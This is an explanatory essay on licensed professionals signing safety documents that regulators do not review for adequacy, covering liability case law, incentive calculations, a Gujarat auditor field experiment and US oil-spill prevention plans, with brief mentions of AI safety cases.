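# Professional attestation of safety documents when no regulator reviews their adequacy

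## What a professional's signature on a safety document says

In many areas of safety regulation, a company that runs something dangerous must have a written safety plan and pay a licensed professional to sign it. The regulator does not decide whether the plan is good enough. Officials either file the signed document or leave it in the company's office and never see it. American engineers sign oil-spill prevention plans under this arrangement, and in British Columbia hired professionals sign reports on how close to a stream a landowner may build. Since 2025, American legislators have drafted related schemes for companies that train AI models, although nobody has yet settled how safe such a model has to be.

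An attestation is a signed written statement by a professional that a document or system meets a stated test. The signatory is the person or firm that signs the attestation and is responsible for it. A licensed professional is someone authorised to practise by a public or professional body, which can revoke that authorisation.

*Final Report of the Review of Professional Reliance in Natural Resource Decision-Making* (Haddock, 2018), written for the government of British Columbia, describes this arrangement, known there as "professional reliance". The government sets the result it wants. The company that wants to log, mine or build hires professionals who decide how to reach that result, and officials focus on monitoring and enforcement instead of approving plans in advance. Haddock added that this is a simplification, since ministries ran several different models under the same name.

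American and European law have a closely related arrangement. In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, McAllister (2012) examined programmes that require a company to hire an accredited private verifier to report whether the company is complying with the rules. Greenhouse gas reporting in the European Union and California works this way.

### What a regulator can do with the document

Officials can check a safety plan in four ways, each taking much more effort than the last. They can check that the plan exists. They can check that it is complete, meaning that every required heading has something under it and the right person has signed the last page. A clerk can do both of these checks. Officials can also carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether an organisation did what a rule or its own plan says, regardless of whether the plan is good enough. That usually takes a site visit.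 Or they can carry out an adequacy review, which judges whether the measures and arguments in the document make the system safe enough. For that, the agency needs staff who know the subject about as well as the person who wrote the plan.

The schemes at issue here leave the adequacy review to the signatory. Much private assessment doesn't include such a review. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation from ACUS, the body that advises American federal agencies on procedure, covers private checks on imported food, children's products and medical devices. It takes its definition of the assessor's job from international standards, which is to demonstrate that a product, process or organisation meets "specified requirements". This works well when the requirements already specified together are sufficient for safety, but otherwise an assessor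 can find full conformity with a rule that doesn't address the danger.

### Accurate, by the book, or safe enough

A signatory can assert that the facts in a document are accurate, that its author followed a prescribed method, or that the system is safe enough. An invented example shows how much these claims differ.

Suppose a company asks an engineer to sign its containment plan for a steel tank of solvent. The tank is ten metres across and holds 1,000 cubic metres, so the liquid stands nearly thirteen metres high when the tank is full. A containment wall, which engineers call a bund, surrounds the tank. It is 1.1 metres high and encloses 1,000 square metres of ground.

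She measures the tank and the wall and finds every figure in the plan correct, so she can sign for the facts. SEPA's *Containment of Bulk Hazardous Liquids at COMAH Establishments* (2008), guidance from the Scottish environmental regulator for major-hazard sites, sets the normal minimum containment at 110 per cent of the capacity of the largest tank, or 25 per cent of the total capacity where there are several tanks. This site has one tank, which holds 1,000 cubic metres, and the wall encloses 1,100. That meets the 110 per cent minimum, so she can sign for the method too.

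The wall would hold a slow leak, because it encloses more than the tank contains. But if the tank splits from top to bottom, the liquid arrives as a surge and some of it may go over the wall, according to *Validation of the Shallow Water model "SPLOT" against experimental data*, a research report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *An experimental investigation of bund wall overtopping and dynamic pressures*, which covers laboratory tests of such failures, adds that they are rare, but that when they happen a large proportion of the liquid is likely to escape, even if the wall survives the wave. If the ground slopes down from the wall to a well that supplies a village, the site may not be safe enough, even though the plan is accurate and follows the sizing rule.

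The difficulty is in the word "may". If there were an empty car park below the wall instead of a well, a sensible engineer might sign for the same tank. To decide either way, she needs an estimate of how often tanks like this one burst and a level of risk that somebody with authority has called tolerable. She needed neither to apply the 110 per cent rule, but she does need them for other lines in the same guidance. One requires the wall to have "adequate strength and durability" without giving a number, so an auditor who checks compliance with it is judging adequacy, whether or not anyone uses the word.

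Aviation has real cases of the same gap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks whether those requirements deal with all the hazards. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and they trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation and the steps that feed into it. Their leading example is the two fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. Their claim about aircraft failures is sweeping and comes from two practitioners summarising their field, but if it is even roughly right, a signature on method covers the part of the work that aviation already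 does well.

The word "certify" also means less than a lay reader is likely to think. The Arizona Legislature's *Certify; certification* defines it for registered professionals as "an expression of professional opinion regarding facts or findings" and excludes any warranty or guarantee. Section 6735.5 of the California Business and Professions Code has the same effect for engineers. The US National Society of Professional Engineers, in *Position Statement No. 10-1750*, calls for more laws of this kind, arguing that an engineer who guarantees the work takes on liability that insurance will not cover. In these states, then, a certificate of safety is a competent person's opinion that the thing is safe. The phrase "facts or findings" fits the measurements of a wall better than a judgment about how much risk a village should bear.

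### A safety case and a checklist

Industries that want the third kind of assertion in writing often ask for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

For the tank, the claim might be that solvent will reach the well no more often than a stated rate. The argument would divide spills into leaks and bursts. The wall deals with leaks, and its measurements are the evidence. For bursts the company would have to show something else, perhaps recent weld inspections and a ditch that catches whatever comes over the wall. A checklist for the same site would cover whether there is a wall and whether it meets the 110 per cent figure, is impermeable and resists corrosion. Someone could truthfully tick every item without having to explain why those items make the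 site safe, or to address bursts at all.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper on the most capable AI systems, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that a safety case must show an outcome, that the system is safe enough. It cannot rest on the product (the design follows the standard) or the process (the developer used the best available tests). The reader assumes the system is unsafe until given a convincing argument that it is safe. Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics concluded that design rules did not push companies to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively.

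Critics of safety cases hold that they give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. The critics' objection is stronger under attestation. Bloomfield and Rushby value a safety case partly because it gives other people something to challenge before anyone grants permission to operate. If no official reads it, the signatory may be the only person who challenges it, and the value of the signature then depends on whether the signatory notices a missing branch of the argument.

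A signatory can also drift back towards the checklist without meaning to. McAllister collects examples from private auditing. In Australia, many auditors of compliance programmes relied on management-system documents and interviews with senior managers, and did not look at how the system worked in practice. A researcher in Asian garment factories watched auditors finish inspecting the factory floor in thirty to forty-five minutes.

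### What a licence adds

A professional's signature on a safety document is backed by a licence that the signer can lose. Haddock's review describes how this works in British Columbia, where provincial laws give professional associations exclusive rights, such as the right to practise or to use a title. In return, the associations test applicants, write codes of ethics and standards of practice, and discipline members, with penalties ranging from a mild reprimand to loss of membership. A member who cannot work without the licence would then lose their livelihood, separately from any negligence claim in court.

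Provincial regulations depend heavily on professional attestation. They typically define a "qualified professional" as someone who is registered with the relevant association, acts under its code, is subject to its discipline, and has enough training and experience for others to rely on. In practice, professionals decide for themselves whether they meet the last condition.

Haddock found few problems with the entry tests, but the controls after entry were weaker. The engineers' association twice asked its members to approve compulsory continuing education. In 2009, 57.7 per cent voted in favour, short of the two-thirds required by law, and in 2015 support fell to 44 per cent. Audits covered the work of only a very small percentage of members each year. The codes of ethics were mostly statements of high principle, and disciplinary panels can hesitate to find that ordinary substandard work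 breaches such a code, because the finding seems to brand the member as dishonest or incompetent. The associations' resources also varied enormously; the engineers and geoscientists had 78 staff for 34,000 members, while the agrologists had three for 1,600.

Haddock examined institutions and did not assess how well individual professionals did their jobs, so none of this shows that the signed work was bad. It does show that professionals who sign can face a weaker threat of penalties than their credentials suggest.

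### Why governments hand the review over

The most common reason is that the agency has too few staff. McAllister notes that 9.1 million food shipments entered the United States in 2006 and the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of them, a little over one per cent. The number of facilities under the Clean Water Act doubled in about ten years while state enforcement budgets stayed flat. In British Columbia, the government employees' union told Haddock that the natural resource ministries had lost about 1,500 positions, almost a quarter, between 2001/02 and 2016/17. The union had an interest in showing large losses, but another staff association, representing licensed professionals in government, reported a similar fall in its membership.

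Speed and cost are also reasons to rely on private professionals. ACUS lists quicker permission to sell a product among the possible benefits to companies, and expects private expertise to make regulation cheaper for agencies. The operator pays the professional's fee. The British Columbia government also argued that a second review duplicated the first and burdened business with red tape, because its own professionals and the industry's belonged to the same associations and followed the same codes. This argument does not account for the two reviewers having different employers.

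According to McAllister, agencies learn how their rules work by assessing compliance, and an agency that delegates this work may in time lose the ability to supervise the people who do it. The government also learns less about each site from a verifier who reports only a yes or a no than it would from an inspector. ACUS insists that the agency remains responsible and has a duty to oversee the private assessors, for example by auditing a certain number of assessments each year. Haddock found that attitudes could hinder this oversight even where officials had the legal power to ask questions. Some officials took professional reliance as a political direction to defer, and some professionals disputed a ministry's right to ask for the reasons behind their opinion.

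A standing worry about all these schemes is that the party being judged chooses and pays the judge. As McAllister points out, a company can shop around for a favourable verifier, and the verifier serves two parties with different interests. Haddock heard of professionals whose employers told them to change an opinion, supervisors who altered a professional's document and signed it themselves, and people who lost their jobs for refusing to change their view. He did not investigate the merits of these cases. He also observed that a government can rely on professionals who are not reliable, since "reliance" means dependence or trust and "reliable" means consistently good.

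Four questions help to tell which of the two a given scheme has produced: who signs and what exactly that person asserts, what the regulator does with the signed document, what the signatory stands to lose if it is wrong, and what happened once people began to depend on it.

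## How liability is meant to make signatories careful

Suppose the engineer from the solvent-tank example signs the plan as safe enough. A year later the tank splits and solvent reaches the village well. Several people can now try to hold her liable for signing, and each must prove something different.

The company that hired her can sue for breach of contract or for negligence, which means failing to take the care that the law requires. It has the simplest claim, because she agreed to do the work for it, but the contract may cap what she owes. The villagers who fell ill have no contract with her, so they would have to sue in negligence and show that she owed them a duty of care. A bank that lent the company money because it trusted her certificate would have to sue for negligent misstatement, the branch of negligence that covers financial loss from careless words, which courts have kept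 narrow.

Prosecutors can also act if she lied. Under American federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. An engineer who falsely wrote that she had visited the site could be prosecuted, but not one who visited, gave too little thought to bursts and honestly believed the plan was good. Her professional body can also suspend or remove her licence for a poor review, even if she told the truth and the tank never leaked.

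### Who can sue over a wrong certificate

Courts worked out many of these rules in disputes over company accounts. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet gave a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. An employee had added a single false entry of $706,843 to the ledger, and the auditors apparently never looked at the seventeen odd-looking invoices behind it. A lender that had relied on one of the copies lost money, and a jury awarded it $187,576 for negligence.

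Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, threw out that verdict. If an honest mistake were enough, he wrote, accountants would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Only the client who had paid for the audit could sue over such a mistake. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight for the buyer. That buyer could sue because the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform him.

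Cardozo sent the lender's fraud claim back for a new trial because of how the auditors had worded their certificate. They certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books, and they gave their opinion that it showed a true picture of the company's finances. Someone who certifies a fact as known to be true, without knowing it, is liable for deceit even if she believed it. An opinion is fraudulent only if the signatory didn't genuinely hold it, although a jury can infer that from a very thin investigation. A signatory is therefore safer giving an opinion, so Arizona's definition of certification as professional opinion probably helps its engineers.

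The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar line in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, and claimed that the £1.3 million profit in Fidelity's audited accounts should have been a loss of more than £400,000. The judges held that an auditor is liable for financial loss only to a known recipient who relies on the statement for a specific purpose that the auditor knew about. Parliament requires company audits so that shareholders can exercise their rights as a group at the general meeting. Caparo lost because it had used the accounts to decide whether to buy the company.

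California's Supreme Court considered the same problem in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Arthur Young had given an unqualified opinion on Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. An expert for the investors calculated that the company had actually lost more than $3 million in 1982, and he listed more than 40 deficiencies in the audit. The jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for negligence.

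Chief Justice Lucas and the majority held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to the client. Outsiders can sue over a negligent misrepresentation if they relied on it in a transaction that the auditor meant to influence, and a wider group can sue for intentional fraud. The jury had already cleared Arthur Young of both, so the court overturned the award. The court counted at least nine states that followed a rule close to Cardozo's, and only three whose highest courts had allowed claims by outsiders whose reliance was merely foreseeable. Most took the middle position that California now adopted.

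Under these rules, it matters who receives a signed safety document. A regulator can be a known recipient. Maitland Chambers' *The Law Society v KPMG Peat Marwick & Ors* (2000), a barristers' summary of an English case, describes a judge's ruling that accountants who reported on solicitors' accounts owed a duty of care to the Law Society, which received the reports. The Society had money at stake because it ran a fund that compensated the clients of dishonest solicitors. An environmental agency, by contrast, usually loses little when a tank bursts. If the plan stays in the company's office, as it does under some schemes, hardly anyone outside the company can claim to have relied on it.

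### When someone gets hurt

The villagers who drank the water are in a better legal position than the bank. Cardozo accepted that a careless manufacturer can owe a duty to a stranger whom its product injures, because the manufacturer has set a physical force in motion. He would not extend that duty to the circulation of words. American judges still make a related distinction. An opinion in the Harvard casebook chapter *B. Economic Harm* applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness injures a third party, but not when it only costs a third party money.

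One practical reason for the difference is that a burst tank can poison only the people its contents reach, whereas any number of lenders can read a copy of a balance sheet. Another is that a lender can commission its own audit or refuse to lend, while the villagers have probably never seen the containment plan and had no chance to bargain over it.

A safety certificate doesn't fit neatly on either side, because the engineer didn't release the solvent and only wrote that the company could store it safely. Two English cases suggest how a court might treat her. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a ship classification society, a private body that inspects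 ships, had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs. It sank, and the House of Lords refused to let the cargo owners sue the society, partly because shipping law already divided such losses between cargo owners and shipowners. Physical damage to property is therefore not always enough to support a claim, and people who are injured have the strongest one.

Professionals who advise without making the final decision have tried to claim the same protection as auditors. In *Beacon Residential etc. Assn. v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill*, homeowners sued two architectural firms over designs that allegedly made their homes unsafe and uninhabitable for much of the year. The trial judge dismissed the claim, relying on the ruling about Osborne's auditors. In 2014 the California Supreme Court let the claim proceed.

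After establishing that the engineer owed them a duty, the villagers would still have to show that a careful engineer would have noticed the danger, and that this engineer's refusal to sign would have changed the outcome. The company could argue that it would have found another engineer to sign within a week.

### Careful compared with whom?

A court decides whether the engineer was negligent by comparing her work with a standard of care, the skill and diligence it expects of a competent member of her profession. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, the trial judge told the jury to compare the accounting firm's skill and learning with those of reputable certified accountants in the same community.

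The best-known English version comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The hospital won. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that the accepted practice must have a logical basis.

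If common practice alone set the legal standard, a profession could protect all its members by being uniformly lax. American courts dealt with this in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio receiver would have warned them about. Going without a receiver was common, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo and found the tugs at fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), an article on the legal duties of AI developers, uses the case to show that common practice is not the same as reasonable practice.

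These tests are much harder to apply when the profession has no common practice. Suppose ten competent engineers would review a new kind of tank in ten different ways. A careful signatory then has no accepted practice to cite in her defence, and a careless one may find an expert who did no more than she did. The court has to work out for itself what was reasonable, as it did for the tugs. That is harder for the tank because nobody may have a good estimate of how often it fails or how much a longer review would have helped, whereas the price of a radio and the value of a load of coal are easy to establish.

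The judge and jury will assess the safety argument after the accident. Cardozo noted in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* that people readily find grounds for suspicion once they know how things turned out. A missing branch of the argument that looked unimportant when the engineer signed may look like an obvious omission once solvent has contaminated a well.

Even in a mature profession, people can dispute whether work met the standards. American auditors had ten broadly worded standards by the time of the Osborne case, and a commonly used guide took more than 1,000 pages to explain them. The parties still spent thirteen weeks before a jury arguing over the audit of a company with one main product. Reviewers of AI safety cases have far less guidance. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST, already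 carry potential legal weight because courts ask what was reasonable. Such documents could help a court decide whether a developer followed a sensible process. They would be less help in judging a signed statement that the system is safe enough, unless they also gave an acceptable level of risk.

### Why the signatory and not only the company?

The law can hold the engineer liable even though the company owns the tank and profits from it. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) analysed when the law should impose this kind of liability. He uses "gatekeeper" to mean a private party who can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't certify false accounts.

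Kraakman set four conditions for making gatekeepers liable. The misconduct must be serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack sufficient private reasons, such as protecting their reputation, to stop it on their own. They must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Finally, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

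The solvent tank may well meet the first condition, since a small company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a poisoned well. The third condition is more doubtful when the company chooses its own engineer, because her refusal to sign protects the village only if other engineers would also refuse or someone finds out that she did. The fourth depends partly on the standard of care, because a rule can't induce a signatory to look for a problem if nobody can say what a proper check involves.

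Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) addresses a different weakness of liability. People are "judgment proof" when they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Someone who owns $1 million would lose the same amount in a $10 million accident as in a $1 billion one. Shavell showed that such people tend to take too little care, but that a negligence rule can still make people with fairly modest assets careful, because anyone who takes the required care avoids liability altogether.

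Some accidents could cause more damage than any plausible defendant could pay for. Kierans and colleagues note, for example, that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap makes it more likely that victims will get some money quickly, but it doesn't limit the size of the accident.

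### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a failure would cost $1 billion. A careful review costs $1.5 million more than a careless one and cuts the chance of failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduction is worth $10 million to society on average, far more than the extra cost of the review.

The signatory, however, can pay at most $50 million, and courts find a careless signatory liable after only half of failures, because some claimants lack evidence and others can't show that she owed them a duty. If she is careless, she can expect to pay 2 per cent × 50 per cent × $50 million, or $0.5 million. How much of this she would save by being careful depends on the legal rule.

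| Legal rule | Expected payment if careless | Expected payment if careful | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard, with care as a complete defence | $0.5m | $0 | $0.5m |
| Vague standard, with careful signatories still liable after 30% of failures | $0.5m | $0.15m | $0.35m |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In every row, care saves the signatory less than the $1.5 million it costs. A signatory whose only reason to take care was to lower her legal bill would therefore be careless under all three rules, including immunity, which some American proposals would give to AI verifiers.

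The $50 million ceiling on her stake is the main reason care doesn't pay for itself. With a clear standard, her stake would have to reach $150 million for care to break even, since 2 per cent × 50 per cent × $150 million is $1.5 million. With the vague standard, it would have to reach about $214 million. Better enforcement alone wouldn't be enough, because even if courts caught every careless signatory, care would save her only $1 million, less than the $1.5 million it costs.

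Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that a vague standard can lead people to take too much care when a little extra makes a court much less likely to find against them. Here, extra care helps only a little in court, and the signatory has too little at stake for the effect to matter.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a client who wants only the signature has good reason to hire a careless reviewer, who can charge less. A careless reviewer who charged for her expected liability would need $0.5 million on top of her other costs, while a careful one would need $1.5 million.

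The calculation measures only how much the threat of being sued adds to an engineer's incentive to be careful, and with these numbers that is not much. It leaves out other incentives. Many engineers do careful work because they don't want to poison anyone, and a reputation for good work can bring in clients.

### What insurance and a licence change

The signatory probably doesn't have $50 million of her own. Most of it would come from professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims against a professional for faulty work, up to a limit. Suppose her policy covers everything above the first $1 million. Under the clear standard, care now saves her only $10,000 of her own money.

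The rest of the incentive passes to the insurer, which can pass it back through lower premiums for careful reviewers if it can tell them from careless ones. With a $50 million limit, the discount could be up to about $0.5 million. If the law required a $200 million policy, the discount could be nearly $2 million, which would more than cover the cost of being careful. The larger policy would also address the problem Shavell identified, because victims could collect more than the signatory owns. But the insurer would have to know what a careful review looks like, and for a new technology it may know less than the signatory. If it charges everyone the same premium, the larger policy compensates more victims without making anyone more careful.

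Insurers can also refuse to cover a type of work, as British insurers did with much fire-safety work and as some now do with AI. An exclusion puts the signatory's own savings at risk, which in theory should make her more careful, but she may stop signing instead. Those still willing to sign may have few assets to lose, and victims would then get very little from them. Professional indemnity policies normally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the professional did the work, so an exclusion that starts this year can leave her uninsured for something she signed five years ago.

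Insurance can't replace a lost licence, and a professional body can take one away without waiting for an accident. Suppose losing her licence would cost the signatory $10 million in future income. If she lost it only after a failure in which a court found her careless, the threat would add $0.1 million to the expected cost of a careless review. If the professional body instead re-examined one review in five and always recognised a careless one, carelessness would cost her an expected $2 million per review, even if no tank ever burst. That is more than the $1.5 million cost of doing the job properly.

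Frequent checks can therefore do more to encourage care than a very large penalty that is rarely imposed, but they depend on a standard that inspectors can use to tell careful reviews from careless ones. If inspectors condemned half of careless reviews and 30 per cent of careful ones, the expected gain from care would fall from $2 million to $0.4 million. Someone also has to carry out the checks, and the professional associations in British Columbia seldom did.

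### The Gujarat trial

A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best available evidence on the effects of checking and payment. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how private auditors of industrial plants got work and were paid.

Gujarat had required these audits since 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use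 and gave them little more than a formal review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to audits by private firms. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 of them in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system. Plants in the treatment group could no longer choose their auditor and were assigned one at random. A central fund paid each of these auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.

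Staff from independent engineering colleges then did back-checks, repeating a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings in the treatment group, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about the checks but not which readings they would cover. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

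Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system as well. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

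The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working for plants in both groups at the same time reported more pollution under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the treatment group had simply drawn more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. In the treatment group, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

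A separate survey, about six months after the last audits, found that plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was smaller and statistically insignificant. The biggest reductions came at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

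The trial can't show which change produced the results, because every treatment plant got the whole package. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonuses began. This hints that the bonuses mattered by themselves, but the researchers hadn't randomised them separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant.

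The trial tested changes to how auditors were paid and checked, not liability. It didn't change who could sue an auditor or what a court would ask, and auditors in both groups formally risked losing their certification. False reporting was widespread under the old system despite that risk, which suggests that a penalty does little to deter it if nobody checks the work.

The auditors also had a much easier question to answer than the engineer with the solvent tank. They reported how much pollution came out of a chimney or a pipe, which somebody else could measure again. A second engineer could re-measure the containment wall too, but if the two engineers disagreed about whether the village was safe enough, the back-check would leave the regulator with two opinions and no way to avoid deciding which to believe.

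## Oil-spill prevention plans certified by engineers in the United States

Under a 1973 rule, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires sites that store oil near water to have a Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure (SPCC) plan. The owner writes the plan or hires someone to write it, a licensed engineer certifies it, and it stays at the site. EPA doesn't approve the plan and usually hasn't seen it.

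The oil-spill prevention rule, Part 112 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers a site that holds more than 1,320 gallons of oil above ground (about 5,000 litres), or more than 42,000 gallons in buried tanks, if a spill could reasonably reach navigable waters or the shore (*Applicability, Definitions, and General Requirements for All Facilities*). Vegetable oil and animal fat count as oil. EPA's *Oil Pollution Prevention; Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure Plan Requirements* (2006), which explains amendments to the rule, lists farms, hospitals and religious organisations among those affected.

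Owners decide for themselves whether the rule applies, although the head of an EPA regional office can review that decision, according to *Applicability* (2013), a chapter of EPA's guidance for inspectors. Owners must base the decision on the site's terrain and ignore any existing walls, so even a well-built wall doesn't exempt a site from having a plan.

The owner keeps the plan at the site if staff are there for at least four hours a day, and otherwise at the nearest field office. EPA officials can read it there during working hours. Abilene Christian University's *SPCC Plan* (2022) is a typical example. The consultancy HRP Associates wrote it for the university, and a Professional Engineer certified it. A notice at the front restricts it to authorised people at the two organisations and to regulators and emergency authorities.

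EPA can still overrule the engineer. If a site spills more than 1,000 gallons into water, or more than 42 gallons twice within twelve months, the owner has 60 days to send the agency an account of the site, the cause and the repairs. EPA's regional office can order changes to the plan after receiving this account or after reading the plan on site. One ground for doing so is that a change is necessary to prevent and contain spills, which is a judgement of adequacy. The law therefore lets EPA review a plan's adequacy, but doesn't require it to do so before the tank goes into use.

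According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Further Improve How It Manages Its Oil Pollution Prevention Program* (2012), fewer than 1 per cent of the sites that need a prevention plan must also send EPA a separate plan for responding to a worst-case spill. EPA reviews these response plans and has to approve those from the most dangerous sites.

### What the engineer attests

Under section 112.3(d), a Professional Engineer (someone with a state engineering licence) who certifies an SPCC plan attests that she is familiar with the rule and that she or her agent has visited and examined the site. She also attests that the plan meets the rule's requirements and follows good engineering practice, "including consideration of applicable industry standards", that procedures exist for the required inspections and tests, and that the plan "is adequate for the facility". For certain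 oilfield tanks, which hold water that comes up with the oil, the attestation also covers the procedures for inspecting them and for stopping oil from building up inside.

Whether the site visit took place is a matter of fact, but the engineer need not visit in person. EPA's *Examples of an agent of a Professional Engineer* allows a technician or graduate engineer to go instead, unless good engineering judgement requires her to see the site herself.

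Adequacy is harder to establish because Part 112 doesn't define "adequate" or "good engineering practice", or set a tolerable frequency of spills. The engineer has to rely on what competent engineers do. For example, according to EPA's *Information on SPCC Plans*, an old set of answers from its Dallas office, a containment wall must hold the entire contents of the largest tank, plus "sufficient freeboard" for rain. Anyone can check the first requirement with a tape measure. For the second, the engineer might look up local rainfall and the allowance that other engineers make for it.

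The phrase "consideration of" appears to let the engineer depart from an industry standard if she has an engineering reason. Like the standard of care in negligence, this test depends on the profession having established practices, and oil storage has many. Manufacturers sell tanks built to standard designs, and the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, has published a bulletin on how to prepare these plans. But the Dallas office warned owners against relying entirely on a stock format, because each site has its own hazards.

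If the solvent tank in the earlier example held fuel oil, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for Spill Prevention, Control, and Countermeasure Plans* would require more than a wall of the right size. Where experience indicates a reasonable potential for a tank to rupture, the owner must also predict the direction, rate and total quantity of the flow. An engineer who did that calculation would probably notice that the oil could surge over the wall. But another paragraph of the regulation allows the owner to design containment for "the typical failure mode" and the most likely quantity of oil. A top-to-bottom split isn't a typical failure, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether these provisions together require the plan to address it.

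### Equivalent protection and impracticable walls

An owner can replace many of the technical requirements with a substitute that gives "equivalent environmental protection". The plan must explain why the owner is using the substitute and describe it in detail. According to EPA's *Environmental Equivalence* (2013), another chapter of the inspectors' guidance, the substitute need not be mathematically equivalent but must achieve the same outcome.

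For example, the rule normally requires a hand-operated valve on drains that let rainwater out of a walled area. Some electrical substations instead use a device containing a material that swells when it touches oil and plugs the drain. EPA accepts that this may be equivalent if the owner maintains it properly. The engineer should consider whether the device suits the type of oil, how much rain falls, what maintenance the device needs and how close the site is to water. The guidance doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate for the device.

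It does give her one firm limit, which is that an owner can't count the same protection twice. A containment wall doesn't excuse the owner from testing the tank, because the rule already requires the wall. Testing can also find a weak tank before it leaks, while the wall only catches the oil afterwards. An engineer can apply this limit without any figures if she knows which failure each measure is meant to address.

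Owners can't use the equivalence provision to avoid building containment. To go without containment, they must show that it is "not practicable" and explain why in the plan. They must then test bulk tanks for weaknesses, and test valves and pipes for leaks. Unless they have already sent EPA a response plan, they must also write a contingency plan for spills and commit in writing to provide the people and equipment for cleanup. EPA's *PE certification for an FRP if an SPCC impracticability determination is made* confirms that an engineer must certify any SPCC plan that omits containment on these grounds.

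The Dallas office saw the exception as meant for sites with a severe lack of space. It thought owners would struggle to justify the exception on cost, because keeping cleanup crews and equipment ready would not normally be cheaper than containment. It added that a contingency plan can only reduce the effects of a spill after it happens. An engineer who certifies such a plan as adequate is therefore accepting that some oil may reach the water. She has to decide how cramped a site must be to justify that risk, and EPA can correct her decision only if it reads the plan.

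### Small sites that certify themselves

Originally an engineer had to certify every plan. In December 2006 EPA allowed owners to certify their own plans if the site stored no more than 10,000 gallons above ground and its spills in the previous three years had not exceeded the limits above which an owner must send EPA an account. EPA had first proposed requiring ten years without any reportable spill.

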